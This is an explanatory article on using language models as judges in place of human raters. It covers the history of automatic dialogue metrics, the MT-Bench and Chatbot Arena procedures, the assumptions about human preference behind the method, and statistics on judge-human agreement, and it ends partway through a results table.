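# Why LLM-as-a-judge assumes alignment with human preferences, and what breaks when the assumption fails

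## How did language models come to replace human raters?

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), instead of a person, scores an AI system's answer or picks the better of two. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against rules, criteria or preferences. The systems evaluated here are mostly dialogue systems (chatbots such as ChatGPT), and "judge" means the model that does the scoring. Developers took up the method in 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive and the older automatic scores worked badly for conversation. The method assumes that human preference is the right standard for a dialogue system and that the judge shares that preference.

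An LLM judge replaces human labels, which are people's recorded verdicts on which of two answers is better, or their scores for single answers. Researchers use these labels to evaluate systems, and developers also use them to train systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model usually outputs only a number, whereas a judge is typically a general-purpose chatbot working from written instructions.

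### Why a reference text works badly for conversation

Machine translation researchers have long had a cheap automatic score, BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human-written reference translation. BLEU computes a precision Pₙ for sequences of n words, usually for n from 1 to 4, and combines them as b · exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ), where the βₙ are weights and b penalizes outputs that are too short. Because this is a geometric mean, a single Pₙ of zero makes the whole score zero unless the precisions are smoothed.

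Overlap with a reference translation is some evidence of quality because a sentence has fairly few reasonable translations, but a remark in a conversation has many reasonable replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning an evening. One suggests a film. The other can turn it down and ask for something active, or agree and mention that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so if the first is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0.

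The same researchers compared the automatic scores with human ratings. On casual Twitter exchanges, the best metric, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Removing punctuation and very common words lowered this to 0.20. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. By contrast, the ratings from two random halves of the human raters had a correlation of about 0.95.

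Word-overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) answered every message with the same reply, made up of the ten most common tokens in the dataset, such as full stops, commas, "the" and "of". This reply scored 3.6 points higher than a neural dialogue model on F-1, another overlap score.

### From trained metrics to prompted judges

One response was to train a metric on human labels. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers score 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, then trained a neural network, ADEM, to predict the scores. ADEM turns the conversation, the reference reply and the system's reply into vectors, and gives a higher score when the system's reply is closer to the other two. Its rank correlation with human scores on unseen conversations was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU. But ADEM still needed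 a reference reply, and in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that simply reversing the order of the words could make it produce wrong scores.

Mehri and Eskenazi then removed the need for a reference reply. Their metric, USR, uses a pretrained language model to score separate qualities of a reply, such as whether it sounds natural and whether it draws on the relevant fact, and then combines the scores. It needs no human scores for training. Its correlation with human ratings of single replies was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.48 on another, close to ADEM's, though ADEM was tested on different data.

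The language models used as judges in 2023 needed only a prompt, with no special training for the task. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) contains some of the early prompt templates (NLG stands for natural language generation). ChatGPT receives a text and the name of a quality, with or without a human reference, and returns a score from 0 to 100 or a number of stars. Chiang and Lee (2023) stated the idea of replacing human raters most directly, in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* They gave language models the same instructions, samples and questions as human raters, partly because human evaluation is hard to repeat. Researchers can seldom hire the same people again, and any who return have already seen the task.

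Chiang and Lee's main test used 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early text generator. Three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to its prompt, and they rated the human stories higher on all four. So did ChatGPT and an OpenAI model named text-davinci-003. Two other models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference for the human stories, which suggests that the method arrived when it did because it needed models above a certain level of ability. When asked how enjoyable a story was, ChatGPT sometimes replied that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and Chiang and Lee regenerated the answer until it gave a number.

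### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which also supplied the two datasets that much later work depends on. They wanted human labels for open-ended conversation, which the usual multiple-choice benchmarks did not provide.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns. In one, a system writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six systems answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, casting about 3,000 votes.

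Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website choose what to ask. Two anonymous systems reply side by side, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes for the better reply. Voters are unpaid and need no account. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Its dataset therefore records the preferences of anyone who chose to visit and ask a question, whereas the other dataset records those of a small group following written instructions.

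### One comparison, step by step

Zheng and colleagues give an example that shows the whole procedure. A user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and the open-source Vicuna-13B, each answer with a list of seven points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. One also covers dress code and language, while the other covers the conduct of meetings and communication style.

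The evaluator pastes the question and the two answers into a fixed prompt, under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt requires the judge, here GPT-4, to be impartial and to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It has to write a short comparison and then end with a letter that a script can read, A or B for the winner or C for a tie. Weaker models often fail at this last step. When the researchers tried Vicuna-13B as a judge without further training, 22.5% of its outputs were unusable under the same prompt.

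When the dress-code list came first, GPT-4 chose it, with the explanation that it was more detailed and covered more topics. The evaluator then swapped the answers and ran the prompt again. GPT-4 chose the other list, which now came first, with the same explanation.

The researchers handle such cases conservatively, counting a system as the winner only if the judge picks its answer in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie. They also mention the option of putting the answers in random order and asking only once instead of twice. Individual verdicts remain unreliable, but the advantage of coming first evens out over many questions. Evaluators also differ in whether they let the judge declare a tie. Gu and colleagues describe prompts with two options (one answer must win), three (a tie is allowed) and four (the judge distinguishes "both good" from "both bad").

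Evaluators use the verdicts to calculate a system's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, which depends heavily on how they count ties. In an invented example with 80 questions, the first system wins 36 in both orders, the second wins 20, and 24 are ties. The first system's win rate is 64% (36 out of 56) if the evaluator leaves out the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 45% if ties count as comparisons that nobody won. The agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, also depends on how ties are counted. If a judge and a person disagree only about which items are ties, their agreement rate will be much higher when ties are left out.

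### Three formats and what they cost

The procedure above is pairwise comparison, and the number of calls to the judge grows quickly as systems are added. Six systems make 15 pairs, and judging each pair on MT-Bench's 160 turns, with the answers in both orders, takes 4,800 calls. Twenty systems take 60,800. An evaluator can make fewer calls by comparing every system with one fixed opponent, but then learns less about how the others compare with each other.

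In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues used this format for the MT-Bench score, an average over the benchmark's 160 turns. Grading six systems therefore takes 960 calls and grading twenty takes 3,200, and there is no answer order to swap. However, a judge may give the same score to two answers that it could have told apart side by side, and scores may shift if the judge model changes.

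An early example shows how much the format of an evaluation can affect an LLM judge's scores. When the Vicuna team released their chatbot in March 2023, they had GPT-4 score its answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, with a rival's answer in the same prompt. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), Vicuna's answers earned a total of 704 points when paired with those of Alpaca, a weaker system, but 638 when paired with ChatGPT's. The team divided 638 by ChatGPT's 693 to get their headline claim of more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In the same evaluation, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. The team did call the exercise "fun and non-scientific".

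Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to either format. Unlike BLEU, it uses the reference to check correctness, so an answer in different words can still pass. Zheng and colleagues introduced it for math and reasoning, where GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately. They had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the chatbots' answers, then put its solution into the judge's prompt. In a small test of ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, the judge's failures fell from 14 out of 20 to 3. The method requires one extra solution per question, which can be reused for every system. It also needs questions that have a right answer, and the reference solution must be correct.

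All three cost much less than human raters. The MT-Bench raters received $20 for 20 questions, or about 50 cents a verdict at two verdicts per question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for commonly used judges. If a pairwise prompt has 2,000 tokens, judging a pair in both orders costs 0.06 to 2 cents, plus a little for the text the judge writes. For all 15 pairs of models on MT-Bench, one human verdict per turn would cost about $1,200, and the most expensive judge on the list would cost about $48.

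### Where judges work now

A gap that large makes it unsurprising that LLM judges spread well beyond research papers. Norman and colleagues call the method the dominant way of evaluating language models and refer to hundreds of documented industry deployments, citing the engineering team at the delivery company DoorDash among others. Public benchmarks are the most visible use. AlpacaEval uses a judge to assess how well systems follow instructions, and WildBench does the same for prompts from real users. Developers also cite judges' assessments when they release a model. Vicuna's announcement, for example, lists "GPT-4 assessment" as its evaluation metric.

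A judge can also filter drafts. Gu and colleagues describe loops in which the judge answers a yes/no question about a draft, such as whether it needs changes. Depending on the answer, the draft either passes or goes back for another attempt.

In training, LLM judges replace the human labels used in RLHF. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data from preferences, describes this shift from human annotators to judges. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an off-the-shelf model compares the answers. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from 2024, the model being trained scores its own answers.

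The MT-Bench prompts concern helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglect safety, but expected that a judge could also assess honesty and harmlessness if its prompt were changed. Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, had already done something similar. As Song describes it, a model criticises and revises answers according to a written list of principles, and the results become preference labels. The standard comes from whoever wrote the principles rather than from raters' preferences.

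## What exactly does the method assume about human preferences?

Zheng and colleagues regarded human raters as the gold standard but argued that an LLM judge can stand in for them. They reasoned that developers often train chatbots such as GPT-4 with RLHF, so these models "already exhibit strong human alignment."

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), a study of whether judges overrate their own answers, gives a second statement of the assumption. It says that the technique aims to replace human evaluators and assumes that dialogue systems are aligned on the basis of human preferences. "Dialogue systems" could mean the chatbots under test, which would make the assumption that developers build chatbots to suit people, so people's preferences are the right standard. But the judge is a chatbot too, so the sentence could also mean that the judge has learned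 what people prefer, as Zheng and colleagues claimed.

In context, "dialogue systems" probably means the chatbots under test. Elsewhere in the paper, the term refers to the systems that judges evaluate, and the sentence justifies treating the human vote as the correct answer when calculating a judge's bias. If the researchers had assumed that judges share people's preferences, they would have had no bias to look for. However, the eight models they tested as judges had also written many of the answers, so each was both a judge and a chatbot under test.

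### Three claims in one

The premise combines three claims:

- (a) Human preference is the right standard for a dialogue system.
- (b) Recorded human labels capture that preference.
- (c) The judge's verdicts match those labels.

Each claim can fail while the other two hold. A variation on the opening example in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows how claim (a) could fail. In the original, a user asks how the US central bank's purchases of bonds affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, repeats a few phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B gives three fluent examples, and GPT-4 prefers Vicuna's answer, calling it "relevant and accurate". But one of the examples is wrong, because Vicuna writes that the purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive, whereas they normally push interest rates down. Vicuna's answer is still the better of these two. If its rival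 had instead given one correct example in a plain sentence, both the voters and GPT-4 might still have preferred Vicuna's fuller answer. The votes would then record a real preference and the judge would match them, but the losing answer would have been more useful to someone trying to understand the economy.

Claim (b) can fail when the labels come from the wrong people. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge scored pieces of writing for novelty and for "pragmaticality", roughly whether an expression works in its context. Its novelty scores were associated with the preferences of both expert readers and crowd raters, but its pragmaticality scores matched only the crowd's. An evaluator who wanted to know what experts prefer but had only crowd labels would see the judge agree with the labels and wrongly conclude that its pragmaticality scores reflect expert preferences. The judge was also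 fairly poor at rating pragmaticality, which may explain part of the mismatch with the experts. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, uses Reddit upvotes as labels and lists as a limitation its assumption that upvotes contain information about preferences.

For claim (c), Wataoka and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it cannot see the objects around the user and then gives its list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 as a judge both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 as a judge preferred its own. Both lists are good, so there is no particular reason to doubt the vote, and GPT-4's disagreement with the voter is a difference in taste.

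Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels would reveal the disagreement over the blue items but no problem in the other two cases, where the judge and the labels agree.

### From giving preferred answers to recognising them

Zheng and colleagues also infer that a model trained to give answers people prefer will recognise such answers. Machine translation researchers had reasoned similarly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kocmi and Federmann's suggestion that a model able to translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. This is plausible, since both tasks draw on the same knowledge. But RLHF changes which answers a model is likely to write, whereas a judge has to choose between two finished answers, often written by other models.

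*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether preference training makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. It measures how often a model gives the recorded winner of a pair at least as high a probability as the loser. Open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT did so less than 60% of the time across common datasets.

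Part of the explanation is that preference training deliberately keeps a model close to its starting point. If the training worked perfectly, the model's odds of writing the winner rather than the loser would be

r · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β),

where r is the odds before training, α is the share of raters who prefer the winner, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. Suppose three out of four raters prefer an answer that the starting model is 100 times less likely to write than the alternative. With β = 0.1, perfect training would make the preferred answer about 590 times more likely than the other. With β = 1, the odds would be only 3 to 100, and the model would still favour the answer that most raters rejected.

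Real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the accuracy that this formula typically allows. The researchers attribute the gap to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In their experiments, DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the model had wrong at the start. These models were small, though, and their rankings reflect how likely they were to write each answer. A model may be unlikely to write an answer and still choose it when asked to compare. The study still weakens the idea that preference training works by teaching a model to rank answers as people do.

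Models can also misjudge answers to questions that they can answer correctly themselves. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models learn to produce things more readily than to understand them, whereas people usually find producing harder. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) applied this idea to judges and gave an example in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly, then misjudges the same answer. Such cases, like the math problems that GPT-4 could solve but not grade, show that a model can be able to answer a question but unable to judge answers to it. They don't show how often this happens.

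The best evidence that models that answer well also judge well comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), which ranked 15 models on both skills. For the answering ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and the more technical Arena-Hard. The judging ranking was based on how well each model's verdicts on such pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard.

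But GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would rank high in both, whatever people think of it. The study also excluded every pair on which GPT-4o's preference changed when the order of the answers was swapped, which removed 58% of the items on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. With those items included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. Because the study correlates rankings, it cannot show whether even the best judge is good enough.

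The same paper also uses human preferences to measure both how well models judge and how well they answer. The researchers scored 23 models by how well their verdicts matched human labels from a dataset called HelpSteer3, keeping only pairs with a clear winner. The resulting ranking had a substantial correlation of 0.81 with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena. But the correlation was 0.92 for IFEval, which involves no judging and uses a simple program to check whether a model has followed instructions such as formatting rules. Good judges may write popular answers mainly because stronger models do most things better. Even so, Qwen2-72B matched the human labels better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, 67.9 to 58.0, although it ranked fifteenth of the 23 on Chatbot Arena and Haiku ranked eighth.

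*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual questions, mostly ones with a correct answer. If judging used the same knowledge as answering, a model should judge best on questions that it can answer itself. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do so on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, scoring 89 out of 100 as a judge where its own answer was right and 33 where it was wrong. But all 11 judges in the study tended to approve too many answers. This could widen the gap, because the questions that a judge can answer are often easy ones that other models also get right, so approval is usually the correct verdict.

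To remove this effect, the researchers calculated a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge answers a question correctly, J whether its verdict is correct, and A whether the answer it judges is correct. The link between G and J, once A is accounted for, is

(r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)),

where r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on. With invented correlations of 0.45 for r_GJ, 0.5 for r_GA and 0.6 for r_JA, the result is 0.22, so half of the apparent link disappears. In the study itself, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised it by about 0.35 on average, but then a judge that has the answer wrong may mark down a correct one.

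Correctness is only part of what people prefer, and results for more subjective qualities are mixed. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models matched human preferences between pieces of creative writing 53.9% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing, compared with 58.2% for reward models. A model's reasoning ability made almost no difference. In *LitBench*, however, the strongest general-purpose judges came close to models trained specifically to evaluate stories. In one test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of seven judges overall, came last at noticing omissions, while the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, tied for first. The exact order means little, because the test had only 50 items for omissions and the best and worst judges were 10 points apart, but the paper's main test showed a similar pattern.

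Training can also give a judge a standard that the evaluator did not ask for. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether users' requests were safe. On one multilingual dataset, average accuracy fell from 67% to 58% when the prompt changed the definition of "unsafe", but was 68% when the prompt presented the same altered rules as a way of sorting requests into categories 1 and 2. The judges could evidently apply the new rules, but often fell back on what they had learned about safety when the prompt used that word. The drop was smaller on an English dataset, and accuracy rose slightly on a third dataset. Some models also behaved safely but judged safety badly, and others did the reverse. An evaluator interested in a particular group's preferences could have the same problem, since the judge may fall back on the preferences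 it learned in training.

"Human alignment" can also mean two different things. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, distinguish giving the responses people prefer from responding as people would, and show that training for the first can make a model worse at the second. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a small effect in the same direction across model families. This matters because an LLM judge has to predict human choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 models, before and after alignment training, predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The versions without alignment training predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one, but the aligned versions did better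 in one-shot games and choices between lotteries. Picking one of two answers looks more like a one-shot choice, so these results are not clear evidence against LLM judges, but they do show that alignment training does not improve predictions of human choices in every setting.

### How researchers compare judges with people

Since training guarantees so little, researchers have to check a judge's verdicts directly. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed how commonly cited papers justify using LLM judges and found four recurring assumptions: that the models can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, can work at scale, and save money. The review is qualitative and is not meant to be exhaustive, so it identifies the reasons researchers give but not how common each one is.

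The main evidence in early studies that a model can stand in for human judgment was that its scores correlated with human ones. In measurement theory, which social scientists use to assess tests and surveys, this is evidence of convergent validity, because a new measure gains credibility when it agrees with an established one. That agreement is weaker evidence if the established measure is flawed, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of generated text often rest on vague criteria and inconsistent instructions.

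Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, which many studies use to check LLM judges. It contains machine-written news summaries with human ratings for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. For fluency, the researchers compared the original instructions with the prompts in three of these studies.

| Who rates | Definition of fluency | Scale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human raters | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical | 1 to 5 | Five summaries together |
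| Judge in the first paper | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3 | One summary at a time |
| Judge in the second paper | The original definition, but with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, as the lowest rating | 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 | One summary at a time |
| Judge in the third paper | None | A or B, or 1 to 10 | Two summaries together, or one at a time |

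The change of scale is probably the least serious problem, since a rank correlation ignores units, although a three-point scale produces many ties. The definition matters more. A judge that scores mostly on spelling could still correlate well with people who were rating the sentences, because careless summaries tend to have both bad spelling and bad sentences. The judge would then appear to share the raters' idea of fluency when it was only measuring something that often accompanies it.

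### The case for the assumption

A judge can be useful even if RLHF guarantees nothing. Zheng and colleagues said they aimed to approximate human preferences, not to establish the truth. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no correct answer, and the post's quality depends largely on whether readers like it. They also had evidence that developers who ignore preferences and rely on conventional benchmarks can miss something that matters to users. Untuned LLaMA models did well on those benchmarks, but people often disliked their answers to open-ended questions.

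Low cost is another argument for LLM judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, attributes much of the research on them to the cost of preference data. Liu, Liu and Cohan put the cost of judging a system at about $10 for AlpacaEval and $20 for Arena-Hard, cheap enough to repeat after every substantial change to a model. Chehbouni and colleagues, however, point out that researchers once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as cheap and scalable, but the quality of its data later declined.

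An approximation may be enough if the goal is only to find out which system is better. *Judging the Judges* (2024) concludes that a judge can tell models apart without matching people closely. Suppose people prefer one system's answer in 70% of comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them at random in 25% of comparisons. The judge will then prefer that system in 60% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The system people prefer still wins, though by too small a margin, provided that the judge's errors do not favour its rival.

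## How far do judges agree with people, and what does agreement prove?

A judge that disagrees with people in a quarter of comparisons can still identify the better system if its errors are random. Whether real judges can do this depends on how often they disagree with human labels and on which comparisons they disagree. The original agreement figures come from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on the six MT-Bench systems with roughly 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers.

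They defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and they calculated it with and without ties. With ties, there are three possible verdicts, and GPT-4's verdict also counts as a tie if swapping the answers changed it. Without ties, the calculation includes only comparisons in which both raters chose a winner. On the first turn of each question, the results were:

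| Who agrees with whom | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, holds either way. It also holds on the second turn, where GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, while two people agreed with each other 82% and 67% of the time.

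Some features of the study probably raised agreement. The labellers worked from nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, could skip up to five questions if unsure, and could see a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. But GPT-4 agreed about as often with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors asked their own questions and had no reference solutions. It matched those votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

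### What happens to the ties

The 85% figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons in which neither GPT-4 nor the person called a tie. The published rates give a rough estimate of agreement in the other 484. GPT-4 and the labellers agreed in about 886 comparisons overall (66% of 1,343) and in about 730 of those without a tie (85% of 859), which leaves about 156 agreements in the 484, or 32%. The same calculation for two people gives 27%. Neither GPT-4 nor another person was very good at predicting which answers someone would consider equal.

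Leaving these cases out can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one, though an evaluator who cares only about clear winners may have good reason to do it. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 reached 83% and 84% agreement without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties, they reached only 54% and 53%, compared with GPT-4's 64%. Both gave fewer clear verdicts than GPT-4, partly because they contradicted themselves more often when the order of the answers was switched. The rate without ties leaves out those contradictions instead of counting them against the judge. It covers 1,475 of about 3,060 comparisons for Claude-v1, and 1,944 for GPT-4.

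### How a judge can beat human agreement

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the more popular answer. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If every voter has a 90% chance of picking the more popular answer, two voters agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a voter 90% of the time. These figures are very close to the MT-Bench results without ties, where two people agreed 81% of the time and a person agreed with the majority 90% of the time. A judge that predicted the majority perfectly could therefore have scored around 90%, so GPT-4's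 85% left room for improvement. The gap is larger when ties are included, with 67% for GPT-4 and 81% for a person. However, the majority seems to include the person's own vote, which raises the human scores somewhat.

Zheng and colleagues also asked labellers to reconsider votes that differed from GPT-4's. The website displayed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but the result could equally show that GPT-4 is persuasive. Labellers saw an argument only when GPT-4 disagreed with them, and the study did not test how many would also have changed their minds after reading a fluent argument for the worse answer.

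### Correcting for chance

Two raters who vote at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Without ties there are two possible verdicts, so random votes agree 50% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% gives

(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

With ties there are three, chance agreement falls to about 33%, and GPT-4's 66% gives

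(0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49.

For two people, the corresponding values are 0.62 and 0.45. GPT-4 gets 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement when the evaluator excludes ties, but only about half when ties count.

The chance rates of 50% and 33% assume that raters use every verdict equally often. The full version of Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict. Suppose that people prefer one system's answer in 95% of comparisons, and a judge picks that system 95% of the time at random, regardless of the answers. The two will agree in 90.5% of comparisons (0.95² + 0.05²). That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

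Kappa can also mislead when the correct label is always the same. RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, normally puts the better answer first in every pair. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so even an excellent judge gets a kappa of 0. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the judges in their study had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

### Why close systems are the hard case

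Zheng and colleagues also calculated agreement separately for each pair of systems, again excluding ties. It ranged from about 70% for systems with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Some of this increase is expected, because a judge can score well on an unequal pair merely by favouring the stronger system. The rest is probably because a clear difference in quality is easier to see.

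The overall figure of 85% therefore depends on which systems the researchers included. The six systems ranged from LLaMA-13B, which won no more than about 15% of its comparisons in any category, to GPT-4, which won between 49% and 77% depending on the category, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. A developer comparing a new version of a chatbot with the last one usually has two similar systems, and should expect agreement closer to 70%. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that corresponds to a kappa of only 0.40.

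Random errors by the judge make a real difference between two versions harder to detect. Suppose people prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, with random errors. The judge will then prefer the new version in 52% of comparisons (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3). To show that a win rate differs from 50% by two standard errors, the developer needs about 400 human votes if the true rate is 55%, but about 2,500 verdicts if it is 52%. Verdicts are cheap, so the developer may be able to afford this. But more verdicts will not help if the judge's errors favour one version, and the developer cannot tell from an agreement rate whether they do.

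### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The 2023 results are for models that are now several generations old. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They reused the MT-Bench votes and added RewardBench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items in which one answer is objectively correct.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement and recommend that evaluators treat kappa as the main result.

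Chance explains only part of the gap, though. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement rate of 84.9%. Correcting for a 50% chance rate gives a kappa of 0.70, but the paper reports 0.51. The likely reason is that the raw rate leaves out items that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, about 15 points of the 34-point gap come from chance and the other 19 from ties. A kappa of 0.51 with three possible verdicts also corresponds to a raw agreement rate of about 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. The recommendation is still good, but evaluators who follow it should also state how they handled ties.

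That similarity is surprising, since models improved so much in those three years. The contrast is clearest among OpenAI's models. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. They became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting the votes. The votes may be too inconsistent to leave much room for improvement, or better reasoning may do little to help a model predict people's tastes. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the newest judges might do better in normal use.

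The judges' rankings also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth and GPT-4o fell from eighth to eighteenth. Norman and colleagues report that the largest shift was 14 places, but Llama's ranks in their table differ by 15. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

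Small differences on MT-Bench account for some of this movement. All 21 judges fell within 14 points of kappa there, with an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbours. Sampling error for a single judge is roughly 1.4 points with 2,391 comparisons, so a difference of a few places may be due to chance. On JudgeBench the judges were spread over 60 points, and Llama's kappa of 0.28 is far below Claude Opus 4.6's 0.88. The benchmarks also differ in that MT-Bench measures how well a judge predicts which answer people prefer, while JudgeBench measures how well it identifies the correct one. A judge can be good at one and poor at the other, so an evaluator who chooses by rank on a single benchmark may get a poor judge for their task.

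### How agreement changes with the task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) has the widest comparison across tasks. The researchers assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated, and had 11 models rate the same items. Wherever possible, the models received the human raters' original instructions. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, which did best or joint best on average. The human ceiling, estimated where the dataset allowed, is the agreement between a single person and the combined verdict of all the raters.

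| What is rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, ordinary items (LLMBar) | Kappa | 0.84 | Not available |
| Instruction following, adversarial items (LLMBar) | Kappa | 0.58 | Not available |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
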